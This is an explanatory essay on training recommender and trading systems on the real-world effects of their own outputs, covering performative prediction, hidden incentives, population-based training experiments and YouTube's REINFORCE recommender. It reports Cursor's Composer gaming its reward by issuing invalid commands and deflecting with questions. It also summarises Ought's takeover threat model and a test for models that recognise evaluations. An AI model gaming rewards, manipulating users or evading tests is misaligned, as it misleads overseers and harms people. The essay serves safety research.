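# What deployed recommender and automated trading systems reveal about training on real-world outcomes

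## What it means to train a system on its effects in the world

Recommender systems, which choose what to show each user of a website or app, and automated trading programs, which place orders on financial markets, often learn from the effects of their own outputs. People or markets respond to those outputs, and the responses become data for the next round of training. Most machine learning systems learn instead from a record of things that have already happened. An image classifier, for instance, learns to match labels that people attached to a set of photographs, and its outputs can't change the photographs.

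*Outcome-coupled training* updates a system using a signal from real events that its own outputs helped to cause, such as clicks, watch time or profit. Engineers could train a video feed on viewing sessions from before it existed, and a share-trading program on ten years of old prices. Both would then be learning from a fixed dataset. Once the feed trains on how long people watch the clips it selected, its data come from viewers whose behavior, and perhaps taste, it has already influenced. The trading program's buying pushes the share price up before its order is complete, so the profit it learns from partly reflects its own effect on the price.

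Researchers disagree about what such training produces. Some expect systems to act as if they were pursuing a goal, influencing viewers or prices to reach it, while others see a feedback loop that nobody directs.

### Policies, rewards and horizons

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with learning by acting. A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses an action given what it observes: the feed's policy leads from a viewer's history to the next clip, the trading program's from recent prices and current holdings to an order. The *reward* is the number that training tries to make large, say minutes watched or money made. Because an action can pay off late, training usually scores it by a discounted sum of the rewards that follow, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, writes as

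$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the *horizon*, which is how far into the future rewards count. A $\gamma$ of 0.99 gives a horizon of roughly a hundred steps. When $\gamma$ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the system is *myopic*.

Suppose a loud clip holds a viewer for ten minutes tonight but leaves them so tired of the app that they stay away tomorrow, while a quiet clip holds them for six minutes tonight and brings them back for six more tomorrow. If each day is one step, a myopic feed shows the loud clip because it counts only tonight's minutes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the quiet clip wins, scoring 6 + 0.9 × 6 = 11.4 against the loud clip's 10. Changing this one setting lets training favour clips that bring the viewer back.

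The kind of learning also matters. In *supervised prediction*, the system learns to reproduce the right answers attached to its examples, such as that a particular person watched a particular clip for four minutes. A separate rule, often just "show the clip with the highest prediction", turns predictions into choices. In a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, the system makes the choice and receives a reward only for the option it chose. Nobody finds out how long the viewer would have watched the other clips, so the system has to try options whose value is uncertain. A *contextual* bandit also receives information about the situation before choosing, such as who is watching.

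The formal step from there to full reinforcement learning is small. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) describes the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, as a chain of contextual bandits in which each context depends on earlier states and actions. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) maps this model onto recommenders: the state is the user and their history, the action is the item, the reward is the user's feedback, and the transition between states is the recommendation's effect on the user.

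A bandit algorithm does not model how a clip changes the viewer, but the clip may still do so. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that a system causes in its own data. They call an incentive to exploit this change "hidden" if the learner does not act on it.

### How fast the loop closes

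Engineers use the word "online" for a wide range of speeds. Monolith, a recommender from TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is near the fast end. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes two modes of training. In batch mode, the system stores users' actions and trains on them later. In online mode, it reads new actions as a stream and sends many of the changed parameters to the live servers at intervals of minutes. The software company Cursor updates Composer, its code-writing model, more slowly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company releases a version, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, checks it for regressions and releases it again.

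A platform that retrains once a month on stored logs is still training on real-world outcomes, because the logs record how people reacted to what an earlier version showed them. But a monthly log mixes reactions to versions that may no longer exist, whereas Cursor keeps its training cycle short partly so that the data come from the model being trained or a version very close to it.

Liu and colleagues want fast updates because users' interests drift, sometimes within minutes, and a stale model no longer matches them. They treat the drift as a fact about users. A separate body of mathematics addresses how much of it the recommender causes.

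### When the data depend on the model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the thing it predicts. A feed that predicts you will like a clip puts the clip at the top, and you are likelier to watch it because it is there. In ordinary supervised learning the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the data that appear once a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. The *performative risk* of a model is its average error on the data that it brings about itself:

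$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

where $z$ is a data point and $\ell$ measures the error on it. The parameters now appear twice, and two ideas of a good model come apart. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that the stable model has brought about:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

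A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of all, with every rival judged on the data that the rival would bring about:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap with a biased coin, and their formulas also apply to a clip in a feed. Suppose that 62% of a certain group finish the clip when the feed predicts 50%, and that each percentage point the prediction rises above 50 adds a quarter of a point to the real rate, because the feed then displays the clip more prominently. A model fitted to data collected under the 50% prediction predicts 62%, and using it raises the real rate to 65%. After retraining, it predicts 65%, which raises the rate to 65.75%. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the real rate meet at 66%. The model is then stable, but it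 does not have the smallest error.

| Model | Prediction | Viewers who finish | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to neutral data | 62% | 65% | 0.2284 |
| Stable | 66% | 66% | 0.2244 |
| Optimal | 74% | 68% | 0.2212 |

The optimal model predicts 74%, six points above the actual figure for its viewers, but its error is still lower than if it had predicted 66%. The exaggerated prediction moves viewers to 68%, which is further from 50% and so makes them easier to predict. Raising the prediction from 66% to 74% would add 0.0064 to the error if viewers stayed put, but their movement reduces the error by 0.0096. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes *learning*, which means fitting the world as it stands, from *steering*, which means moving the world to where errors are smaller.

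Plain retraining ends at the stable model because each round takes the current viewers as given. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges there whenever the error function curves strongly enough and the data respond weakly enough to the model. Reaching the optimum takes more information. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that one can check a stable model against its own data, but certifying an optimal one requires knowing how every alternative would have performed on the data it would have produced. Stability also doesn't guarantee quality. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods that seek stable points converge to the highest possible performative risk.

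The basic theory assumes that deploying the same model always yields the same data, whatever came before, but real viewers are affected by what came before. Later versions of the theory add a state that carries over from one deployment to the next, which brings them closer to reinforcement learning.

In trading, acting on a forecast often makes it less accurate, because buying on a prediction uses up the opportunity. *Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) proves that price records from a time when a program was not trading cannot show how well its forecasts will hold up once it trades, however long the records are, because they don't include the market's response to its orders. In the paper's worked example, the best forecaster on old data predicts the whole of a price signal, and another predicts only a quarter of it. When enough money follows the forecasts, the second has the smaller error. Randomising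 some of the trades would reveal the market's response, just as randomising what a feed shows would reveal the feed's effect on users.

### A test for agency-like behaviour

A model can influence its users without having been shaped by that influence. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes this distinction precise by defining an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. In one of its examples, a mouse on ice can head for a square on its left or its right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, so it gets the cheese in 70% of attempts if it heads right and 30% if it heads left. If the cheese were mostly on the left and the mouse had time to learn this, it would head left. A rock that happens to plug a pipe also has a useful effect, but it is not an agent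 by this definition because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

Trained systems are a borderline case. Once training stops, a frozen policy stays the same even if its actions begin to have the opposite effect, like a thermostat that keeps switching on a heater after someone has rewired it to cool. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process and the policy it produces together as the agent, but generally not the frozen policy alone. For a recommender, the relevant question is what retraining would produce if its recommendations began to have different effects.

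*Agency-like behaviour* is behaviour that a system has because of its effect on the outcome, and that would change if someone removed that effect and retrained the system. To test for it, a researcher can remove one effect, such as that of tonight's clip on viewers' tastes tomorrow, while keeping everything else the same, including viewers' present tastes. The researcher then retrains the system and compares the new policy with the original.

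The test must hold viewers at the rate each model in the table brought about, and only then cut the model's influence. The stable model still predicts 66%, while the optimal model falls from 74% to 68%, a six-point drop that only its effect on viewers explains. If the test instead assumed that predictions had never influenced anyone, both models would predict 62%, and it would mistakenly find agency in the stable model too. The equivalent test for the trading program runs it in a simulator where its orders no longer move the price, and checks whether it still buys in a burst just before it sells.

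The same reasoning can reveal influence that a design diagram doesn't show. To keep a recommender from benefiting when it changes people's opinions, some researchers had proposed training it on clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues reply that engineers commonly build such a model from past clicks, which already reflect how opinions changed after people saw the content. If people reacted differently, the predicted clicks would differ, and so would the recommender's policy. On that reading, the recommender still influences its users in a goal-directed way.

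*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the procedure in *Discovering Agents* as theoretical and shows that its result depends on how the modeller draws the causal model. Essentially the same model contains an agent if certain quantities are drawn as separate "mechanism" variables, and no agent otherwise. Naming one effect and one retraining run removes much of that arbitrariness. Researchers still cannot run the full test on a live platform, because they cannot retrain its recommender in a world where clips leave viewers unchanged. They can run it in simulators, but on live systems they have to use partial substitutes, such as changing the reward and observing the result. The test also sets a low bar, since a system can pass with no foresight, no plan and nothing like awareness, as long as training selected the behaviour for its results.

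### Three explanations for one pattern

A *feedback loop*, in which a system's output alters its next input, could make a feed's viewers drift towards angrier clips over a year even if the system learned nothing. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a person's taste moves towards content they like and away from content they dislike, in proportion to the strength of the feeling. Suppose a constant policy shows someone the same item every time. If their affinity for it starts at 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the step size is 0.1 per showing, twenty showings raise the affinity to about 0.81.

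The designers' choices could also explain the drift. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for general readers, reports that YouTube optimised for click-through rate before 2012, then moved to expected watch time after clickbait thumbnails became ubiquitous. Uploaders made the thumbnails, but the company had chosen the measure, and a ranking system that predicted clicks accurately was working as designed.

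Or training may have *found a strategy* that nobody intended, as happened with Composer, Cursor's coding model. According to Jackson and colleagues, the training process at first discarded every example in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer came to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. It also began to respond to risky requests with clarifying questions, because it could not be penalised for code it did not write, and the rate of edits fell. The engineers started counting invalid commands as failures and changed the reward until the editing rate stabilised. This comes close to the test of agency-like behaviour on a product in use, since the behaviour was rewarded, the engineers stopped rewarding it, and it receded. But Composer exploited the way the reward was calculated. Nothing in the account suggests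 that it changed its users.

Evidence can separate these explanations. If replacing the learning system with a fixed rule changes viewers just as much, learning was not needed. If the change begins as soon as the company adopts a new measure, before the system is retrained on viewers' reactions, the designers' choice is the more likely cause. If training found the strategy, the strategy should strengthen as training continues and disappear when the system is retrained without the reward for it. A mix of causes is likely, because designers also choose the time horizon and the reward that make a strategy worth finding.

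### Why the answer bears on catastrophic risk

The worry about catastrophe concerns the training method more than today's feeds. The research organisation Ought (2022) argued for supervising the process by which an AI system reaches its answers, rather than training it on results. One example it gave of training on results is a business adviser that learns to make decisions about trades, product launches and hiring from the returns they bring. Ought reasons that people cannot write down everything they want over the long run, so they train on proxies, which do not fully distinguish a good situation from one that merely looks good. As systems become more capable, more effort goes into scoring well on the proxy. Ought expects that systems will eventually compromise sensors or corrupt institutions if that is the easier way to a high score, and it counts a takeover by AI among the possible results.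 On this view, a feed that changes its viewers to make them watch longer, or a trading program that moves a price to profit from the move, would be an early and mild case of treating people and markets as means. Ought granted in 2022 that systems were not yet good at gaming their measures, though Composer's broken commands are a small sign that they have since become better at it.

On the deflationary view, a social media feed is a short-sighted optimiser. Platforms may care about revenue and loyalty years ahead, but according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they have no good way to trace those results back to a single choice of post, so they train mostly on moment-to-moment engagement. The essay attributes many of the ills of social media to the interaction of people and algorithms, which neither side controls. Markets can be seen in a similar way, since trading programs that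 each follow a simple rule can produce a violent price move that benefits none of them.

Both camps could be right about different systems. The essay describes a measurement limit that companies are working to overcome, and Cursor already plans for tasks on which users give feedback only every few hours. Selection can also happen outside training, when a company compares two versions on randomly assigned live users (an *A/B test*) and keeps whichever scores better over weeks. If Ought's expectation is correct, training a system over a longer horizon on the same users should increase its influence over them, and retraining it with that influence cut off should remove the increase. If the deflationary view is correct, a fixed rule should influence users about as much as a trained one does.

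## Experiments on predictors that change their own data

Krueger and colleagues ran simulations with very small learners to find out which training methods lead a system to exploit its effect on its own data, even when its designers did not intend it to.

### Changing the audience or changing its tastes

If a news site runs inflammatory stories, moderate readers may leave, and the remaining audience is more uniform and so easier to predict. This is *covariate shift*, a change in $P(x)$, the mix of inputs (here, users). Alternatively, the same reader may start clicking on stories that he used to skip. This is *concept shift*, a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the response $y$ to a given input. Krueger and colleagues cite experiments in which seeing a fake news story even once made people more likely to believe it.

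Either shift can come from outside the system, as when a crash predictor trained in summer is first used on snowy roads. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is only the part that the system causes. It can be desirable, since a working collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. It can also happen without benefiting the system. In an example from *Data Feedback Loops*, an image-tagging model labels some of the pictures that people post online, and a later version trains on a fresh scrape of the internet that includes those labels. This can amplify biases in the original data even though nobody rewards the model for spreading them.

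Krueger and colleagues therefore distinguish the incentive from the shift. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way.

If some readers are harder to predict than others, scoring a recommender by accuracy creates an incentive to drive those readers away. The incentive stays hidden when a model learns from one click at a time, because its updates don't depend on who comes back. Engineers may reveal it if they start comparing several models after a month and keeping the most accurate. The surviving model may still not act on it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which stories put those readers off.

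An experimenter who sees no bad behaviour thus can't tell whether the incentive is hidden or the learner is too weak to pursue it. For this reason, Krueger and colleagues built two *unit tests*, named after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code. The tests are so easy that a learner should pursue any incentive that its training reveals.

Hiding an incentive to change people's preferences is different from giving the system an incentive to keep them fixed. Krueger and colleagues usually prefer hiding the incentive, because a reader who changes her mind after a good argument hasn't been harmed.

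### An outer loop that copies the winners

Most of the experiments compare ordinary training with *population-based training*, which tunes neural networks by training many learners side by side. After a set number of steps, called the interval, it scores all the learners, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Then ordinary training resumes.

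This is an *outer loop*, a slower process that selects among learners by their results. Many tuning methods choose only the settings, but population-based training also copies the learners' learned parameters many times in one run, so it can directly spread any behavior that scores well. A 2019 workshop version of the work, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, described this kind of tuning as creating an incentive. By 2020, Krueger and colleagues instead described the incentive as present from the start, with the outer loop revealing it.

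### A bad guess that pays off one step later

In the supervised unit test, the learner receives no inputs. At each step it guesses two random targets, A and B, which both average zero. B always has a variance of 1. A has a variance of $\sigma^2$ unless the learner's previous guess for B was above 0.5, in which case A is exactly zero and easy to predict.

At any single moment, the best guess for both targets is zero. But if a learner always guesses slightly above 0.5 for B, its expected squared error on B rises from 1 to $1 + 0.5^2 = 1.25$, and its error on A falls to zero. Its total error is then 1.25, compared with $1 + \sigma^2$ for a learner that always guesses zero, so guessing slightly above 0.5 for B gives a lower total error in the long run whenever $\sigma^2$ is above 0.25.

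Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, adjusts each guess to reduce the error at the current step. It doesn't account for how a guess about B affects A one step later. Learners trained with gradient descent alone passed the test, and their guesses for B almost never stayed high. Large populations trained with population-based training often failed it. When a learner's guess for B rises above 0.5, the learner has less error the next time the outer loop of population-based training scores it, and the outer loop then copies that learner.

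### A prisoner's dilemma against its own last move

In the reinforcement learning test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its opponent's move is whatever the agent itself did in the previous round. The agent does not observe that earlier move. Its rewards are:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point, whatever the previous move was, and raises the next reward by a full point. An agent that always defects averages −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. With a discount factor $\gamma$, cooperation is the better choice if $\gamma$ is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0, so the designer intends the agent to defect. Cooperation counts as a failure because it represents a recommender that accepts a loss today to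 have easier users tomorrow.

The agent's policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. It learns by REINFORCE, a basic method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. REINFORCE passed the test on its own. When population-based training was added, many agents learned to cooperate. More did so in larger populations (the sizes were 10, 100 and 1,000) and with shorter intervals. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

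Agents cooperated even when the outer loop scored them after every round and so never added up rewards over time. Krueger and colleagues explain this with five agents that have all been cooperating. One switches to defection and earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so the outer loop copies it over one of them. In the next round, the copy earns 1/2 because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, while the original defector earns −1/2 because it now faces its own defection. If the example is extended by one more round, both defectors earn −1/2 and rank below the three cooperators. Even a one-round score carries information about the past, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round.

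An outer loop may reveal the incentive because it scores agents over a longer period, or because it picks up the correlation between an agent's current policy and the situation that policy has produced. Krueger and colleagues isolated each mechanism with a different algorithm. When they used REINFORCE as the outer loop and gave it the total reward over each interval, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. A longer scoring period is therefore enough by itself to reveal the incentive. To isolate the correlation, they removed the outer loop.

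### Cooperation without foresight

The algorithm in that experiment was Q-learning with $\gamma = 0$, which means it ignores future rewards. It keeps a running average of the reward that has followed each move, plays the move with the higher average 90% of the time and picks at random otherwise. In three of the first five runs, it still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time.

If the agent's previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the agent would defect. But the agent usually repeats its previous move, so it mostly samples defection after defection (−1/2 in the table) and cooperation after cooperation (0), which makes cooperation look better than it is.

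In the cooperative runs, however, the agent still switches between cooperating and defecting. During a cooperative streak, its occasional random defections earn 1/2, gradually raising the average for defecting until it overtakes the average for cooperating. The agent then switches to defecting, which earns 1/2 in the first round and −1/2 in each round after that. The average for defecting soon falls below the average for cooperating, which hardly moves because the agent seldom cooperates during this phase. Both averages hovered around −0.07 in these runs. In the other runs, where the agent defected for good, the averages were about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

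Theory gives a reason to expect cycling. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved that learners of this general type can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy, one whose every action is the best available given that the agent follows that policy. Always cooperating is not ratifiable, because an agent known to cooperate would earn more by defecting. They work through Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a smaller, visible prize behind. Adding 1 to each reward in the table above and multiplying the result by 10 gives exactly the payoffs they use. The only ratifiable policy in that problem is to take both boxes, which corresponds to defecting.

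The match is imperfect because the predictor responds to the agent's policy rather than its last move, and because the theorem assumes that random exploration dies away, whereas Krueger and colleagues held it at 10%. Still, the theorem suggests that the Q-learner had not found cooperation as a stable strategy, even though cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analysed a similar cycle between two separate learners playing an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Each learner's estimate for the move it rarely makes becomes outdated, and the two learners' errors become correlated. The cycle disappears if the algorithm updates its estimates for all moves at the same speed. This suggests that a fault in how the algorithm keeps its averages causes the cycle, which can be explained without assuming that the learner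 values the future.

The effect also depended on how the agent was initialized. Krueger and colleagues report in an appendix that they had to fix the starting state as cooperation and give the agent an invented first memory, in which it defected after a defection and earned −1/2. Of 30 agents started this way, 10 learned to cooperate most of the time, whereas agents without such a start always learned to defect. Starting values also matter in related games. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues proved in *Self-play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Q-learners playing against themselves learn to cooperate if their initial estimates are optimistic enough.

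### The simulated news site

The unit tests show that an outer loop can reveal an incentive. To see how this might affect an audience, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each type of user has a loyalty level, which determines how often those users visit, and a level of interest in each type of article.

At each step, the simulator draws a user, the recommender puts one type of article in the top position, and the user clicks on something according to their interests. Loyalty then changes in proportion to the user's interest in the top article, which produces covariate shift. The simulator also raises interest in that article's topic by a small fixed amount and rescales that user type's interests, which produces concept shift. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the click. Krueger and colleagues ran 20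 trials with 20 learners each, with and without population-based training, using matched random seeds. The outer loop of population-based training selected for accuracy every ten steps.

Accuracy and both shifts increased faster with the outer loop, and users' interests ended up further from where they began. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

A more accurate recommender might change its users more simply because it keeps showing them their favourite topics, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the shifts at equal levels of accuracy. Recommenders with the outer loop changed their users more than plain ones did when accuracy was above about 60%, and less when it was below that. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive. If that holds more widely, a test on a weak model could give false reassurance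 about a stronger one.

With the same simulated readers and the same measure of success, adding an outer loop increased the drift. This pattern held only if the user types began in roughly equal numbers and the audience changed faster than its tastes. The readers always become more interested in whatever the site shows them because Krueger and colleagues wrote that rule into the simulator, which they call "an extremely crude representation of reality". The experiment therefore can't establish that news feeds change people, since it assumes that they do. It also can't show how large the effect of an outer loop would be on a real platform, where it is unknown how fast the audience and its tastes change.

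### Moving learners between audiences

A learner benefits from cooperating with its future self only if it is still in the same environment when the reward arrives. Krueger and colleagues based a countermeasure, *context swapping*, on this. They run $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the environment and move every learner to the next copy at each step, so that learner $i$ is in copy $(i + t) \bmod N$ at time $t$. If there are more learners than steps between outer-loop evaluations, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop scores that learner.

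With swapping, a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma gives up half a point and leaves the full point to whichever agent arrives next, which then rises in the ranking at the cooperator's expense. Swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of plain learners, although populations of ten agents scored after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time. No Q-learning agent mostly cooperated under swapping, because an agent's last move no longer determined the situation it faced. The Q-learner's earlier cooperation would still pass the test of agency-like behaviour, even though it came from a stale average, because it disappears after retraining without the effect.

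Context swapping failed on the simulated news site. It made no clear difference to the speed or extent of the shifts under population-based training, and without that training it mainly hampered learning. All the copies start with the same users, but each audience then develops differently, so a recommendation that suits one may not suit the next.

In the closest thing to a replication, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran a modified version of the news site with 100 random seeds and ten recommendations per step. Context swapping slowed the drift in users' interests at first, because learners that keep changing audiences learn more slowly, but later it increased the drift. Training on varied audiences also made the recommenders more accurate, and accurate recommenders showed people the same topics more often.

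Farquhar and colleagues tried another remedy. When the outer loop scored a recommender, they replaced users' current interests with the interests those users would have had without that recommender, for instance under random recommendations. A recommender could still change people's tastes, but doing so did not improve its ranking. This is close to the test of cutting one effect and retraining, applied to the outer loop. Drift fell with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but it did not stop. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift.

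The drift on this simulated site therefore has three sources. Some drift occurs whatever the site shows. Accurate recommendation adds more, even when the outer loop gives no credit for changed tastes. The incentive to change tastes adds a further amount, and only this part resembles pursuit of a goal.

Farquhar and colleagues call something *stable* if a system is unlikely to damage it by accident, and they argue that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if this condition holds. The simulated readers' tastes are not stable. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that people's political beliefs might be, since most people can think for themselves and are subject to many influences, but consider proving stability in any real case an open problem.

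### Outer loops outside the laboratory

Companies that keep whichever version of a recommender performs best in A/B tests are running an outer loop, and at the video platform Kuaishou, AI agents now rewrite recommenders trained on live feedback. Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that it matters how long each user stays with one version. If users stay for a month, a version that makes its users more predictable gets the benefit. If the company reassigned users every day, much of the benefit would go to other versions, as in context swapping, but the news-site experiments give little reason to rely on this as a safeguard. A recommender trained openly for long-term results would not need an outer loop to learn to influence its users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that such a recommender has a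 direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy.

These effects are hard to measure on a live platform. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify how much of a recommender's reward comes from changing users' preferences. Their calculation relied on a simulator, where they could specify how users would otherwise have developed. Real audiences also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) extend the theory of performative prediction to data that shift both in response to the model and on their own, and show when repeated retraining can keep up with the combined shift. Determining which part of that shift the model caused is harder.

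Some safety researchers now make learners short-sighted on purpose. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method meant to prevent multi-step *reward hacking*, in which a learner takes several actions to score well in ways its designers did not intend. The learner optimises only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, so it has no reason to learn a long-range strategy that the overseer would not recognise as useful. The unit tests suggest that a developer could lose this protection by training several versions this way and keeping the one with the best long-run results.

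Krueger has also proposed applying the prisoner's dilemma test to large language models. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS* explains that the test evaluates learning algorithms rather than finished models, so there is no obvious way to give a model the goal. A prompt could state the goal, but the result might depend heavily on the wording, and a model that cooperated might only be imitating the far-sighted people in its training data. Krueger considers it more straightforward to fine-tune the model in the test environment, rewarding it only for the present round. If the model still cooperated, Krueger would take that as fairly strong evidence that it was malign and would advise against deploying it. A pass would be harder to interpret, because the paper describing the test is probably in the training data and a capable model might recognise the test.

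## YouTube's reinforcement learning recommender

YouTube applied REINFORCE to its real audience, using one of the algorithms that Krueger and colleagues tested in tiny learners on simulated users. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019) explain in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* how they adapted it to choose among millions of videos and what happened when they tried it on live traffic.

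The learner was one of many *candidate generators*, each of which proposed videos for a user. A separate ranking model then scored all the proposed videos and selected which ones appeared on the homepage and in the panel beside the video player. The learner could therefore propose an obscure video but could not ensure that it was shown.

### Learning from other recommenders' logs

The *user state* is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a person's history and updates after each new event. It stands for the person's current interests. The policy gives each video $a$ a probability that depends on how well the video's own list of numbers, $v_a$, matches the user state $s$:

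$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(s^\top v_a / T)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(s^\top v_{a'} / T)}$$

As before, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. A higher "temperature" $T$ spreads the recommendations more evenly over the catalogue.

A recommended video that the user doesn't click earns no reward. Otherwise the reward reflects what the user does, such as how long they watch. Each recommendation also gets credit for the rewards that follow it over the next 4 to 10 hours. If $R_t$ is this total, REINFORCE moves the parameters in the direction

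$$R_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

so that well-rewarded recommendations become more likely.

Textbook REINFORCE runs its current policy, observes the rewards and immediately updates the policy. YouTube's engineers could not do this because new data arrived only every several hours, the model went through many updates between deployments, and much of the data came from other recommenders with very different policies. Such data is biased toward videos that those recommenders showed constantly, which will have collected many rewards even if they are mediocre.

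Chen and colleagues demonstrate the bias in a simulation with ten videos whose rewards range from 1 to 10, where the old policy shows the worst videos most often. Uncorrected training ends with a policy that picks each video in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy showed it. By that formula, the best video gets 4.5% of recommendations, while the fifth and sixth best get 13.6% each.

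The remedy, *off-policy correction*, multiplies each update by an *importance weight*, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)/\beta(a \mid s)$, where $\beta$ is the mixture of older policies that produced the logs. If those policies recommended a video to similar users 1% of the time and the new policy would do so 3% of the time, each logged example counts three times. With these weights, the simulated learner found the best video regardless of the old policy. YouTube had no record of $\beta$, so the engineers trained a second output of the same network to estimate it. They also capped the weights at about 20, since a few lucky viewings of a rarely shown video could otherwise dominate training.

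A further correction deals with the fact that users receive a whole page of videos. If the system draws $K$ videos, the chance that a given one appears at least once is $1 - (1 - \pi_\theta)^K$. Training for this chance, instead of for a single best pick, multiplies the update by

$$K(1 - \pi_\theta)^{K-1}$$

With $K = 16$, the multiplier is close to 16 for a video that the policy rarely picks, 3.3 for one with a probability of 10%, and less than 0.1 at 30%. At 30%, the video is almost certain to be on the page, and other videos can gain probability instead. Chen and colleagues call this multiplier the *top-K correction*.

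### What the training signal captured

The importance weight above is a shortened version. The exact weight has three parts:

$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s_t)}{d^{\beta}(s_t)} \times \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)} \times \prod_{t' > t} \frac{\pi_\theta(a_{t'} \mid s_{t'})}{\beta(a_{t'} \mid s_{t'})}$$

The first ratio corrects for how often the new policy would bring users into the state $s_t$, the second corrects for the recommendation made there, and the product corrects for all later recommendations. Multiplying so many ratios makes the estimate extremely noisy. Chen and colleagues kept only the second ratio, accepting some bias to reduce the noise.

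Even without the first ratio, $R_t$ still exposes the learner to the system's influence on its users. If a cooking video leads someone to watch four more that evening, the first video gets credit for all of them, whether it created a new interest or reminded the viewer of an old one. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the method can reveal an incentive to move people into states in which they watch more. Omitting the ratio does mean that training puts most weight on states that were common under the old recommenders and little on states that only the new policy would make common.

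Dropping the later ratios, by contrast, means that the learner in effect evaluates each recommendation as if the old recommenders will choose everything after it. Suppose that people who see an introductory video watch 10 more minutes afterwards, or 60 more if the next recommendation is a particular series. The old recommenders offered that series a tenth of the time, so in the logs people watched an average of 15 minutes after the introduction. The learner would score a familiar video that leads to 20 minutes higher. But if the new policy would offer the series four-fifths of the time, the introduction would lead to an average of 50 minutes.

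Retraining weakens this limit. The series itself earns high rewards, so the next version of the system recommends it more often. Once the series follows the introduction more than a fifth of the time, the introduction scores higher than the familiar video in the logs. Repeated training could thus produce a two-step route to longer viewing, even though no single round involves planning two steps ahead.

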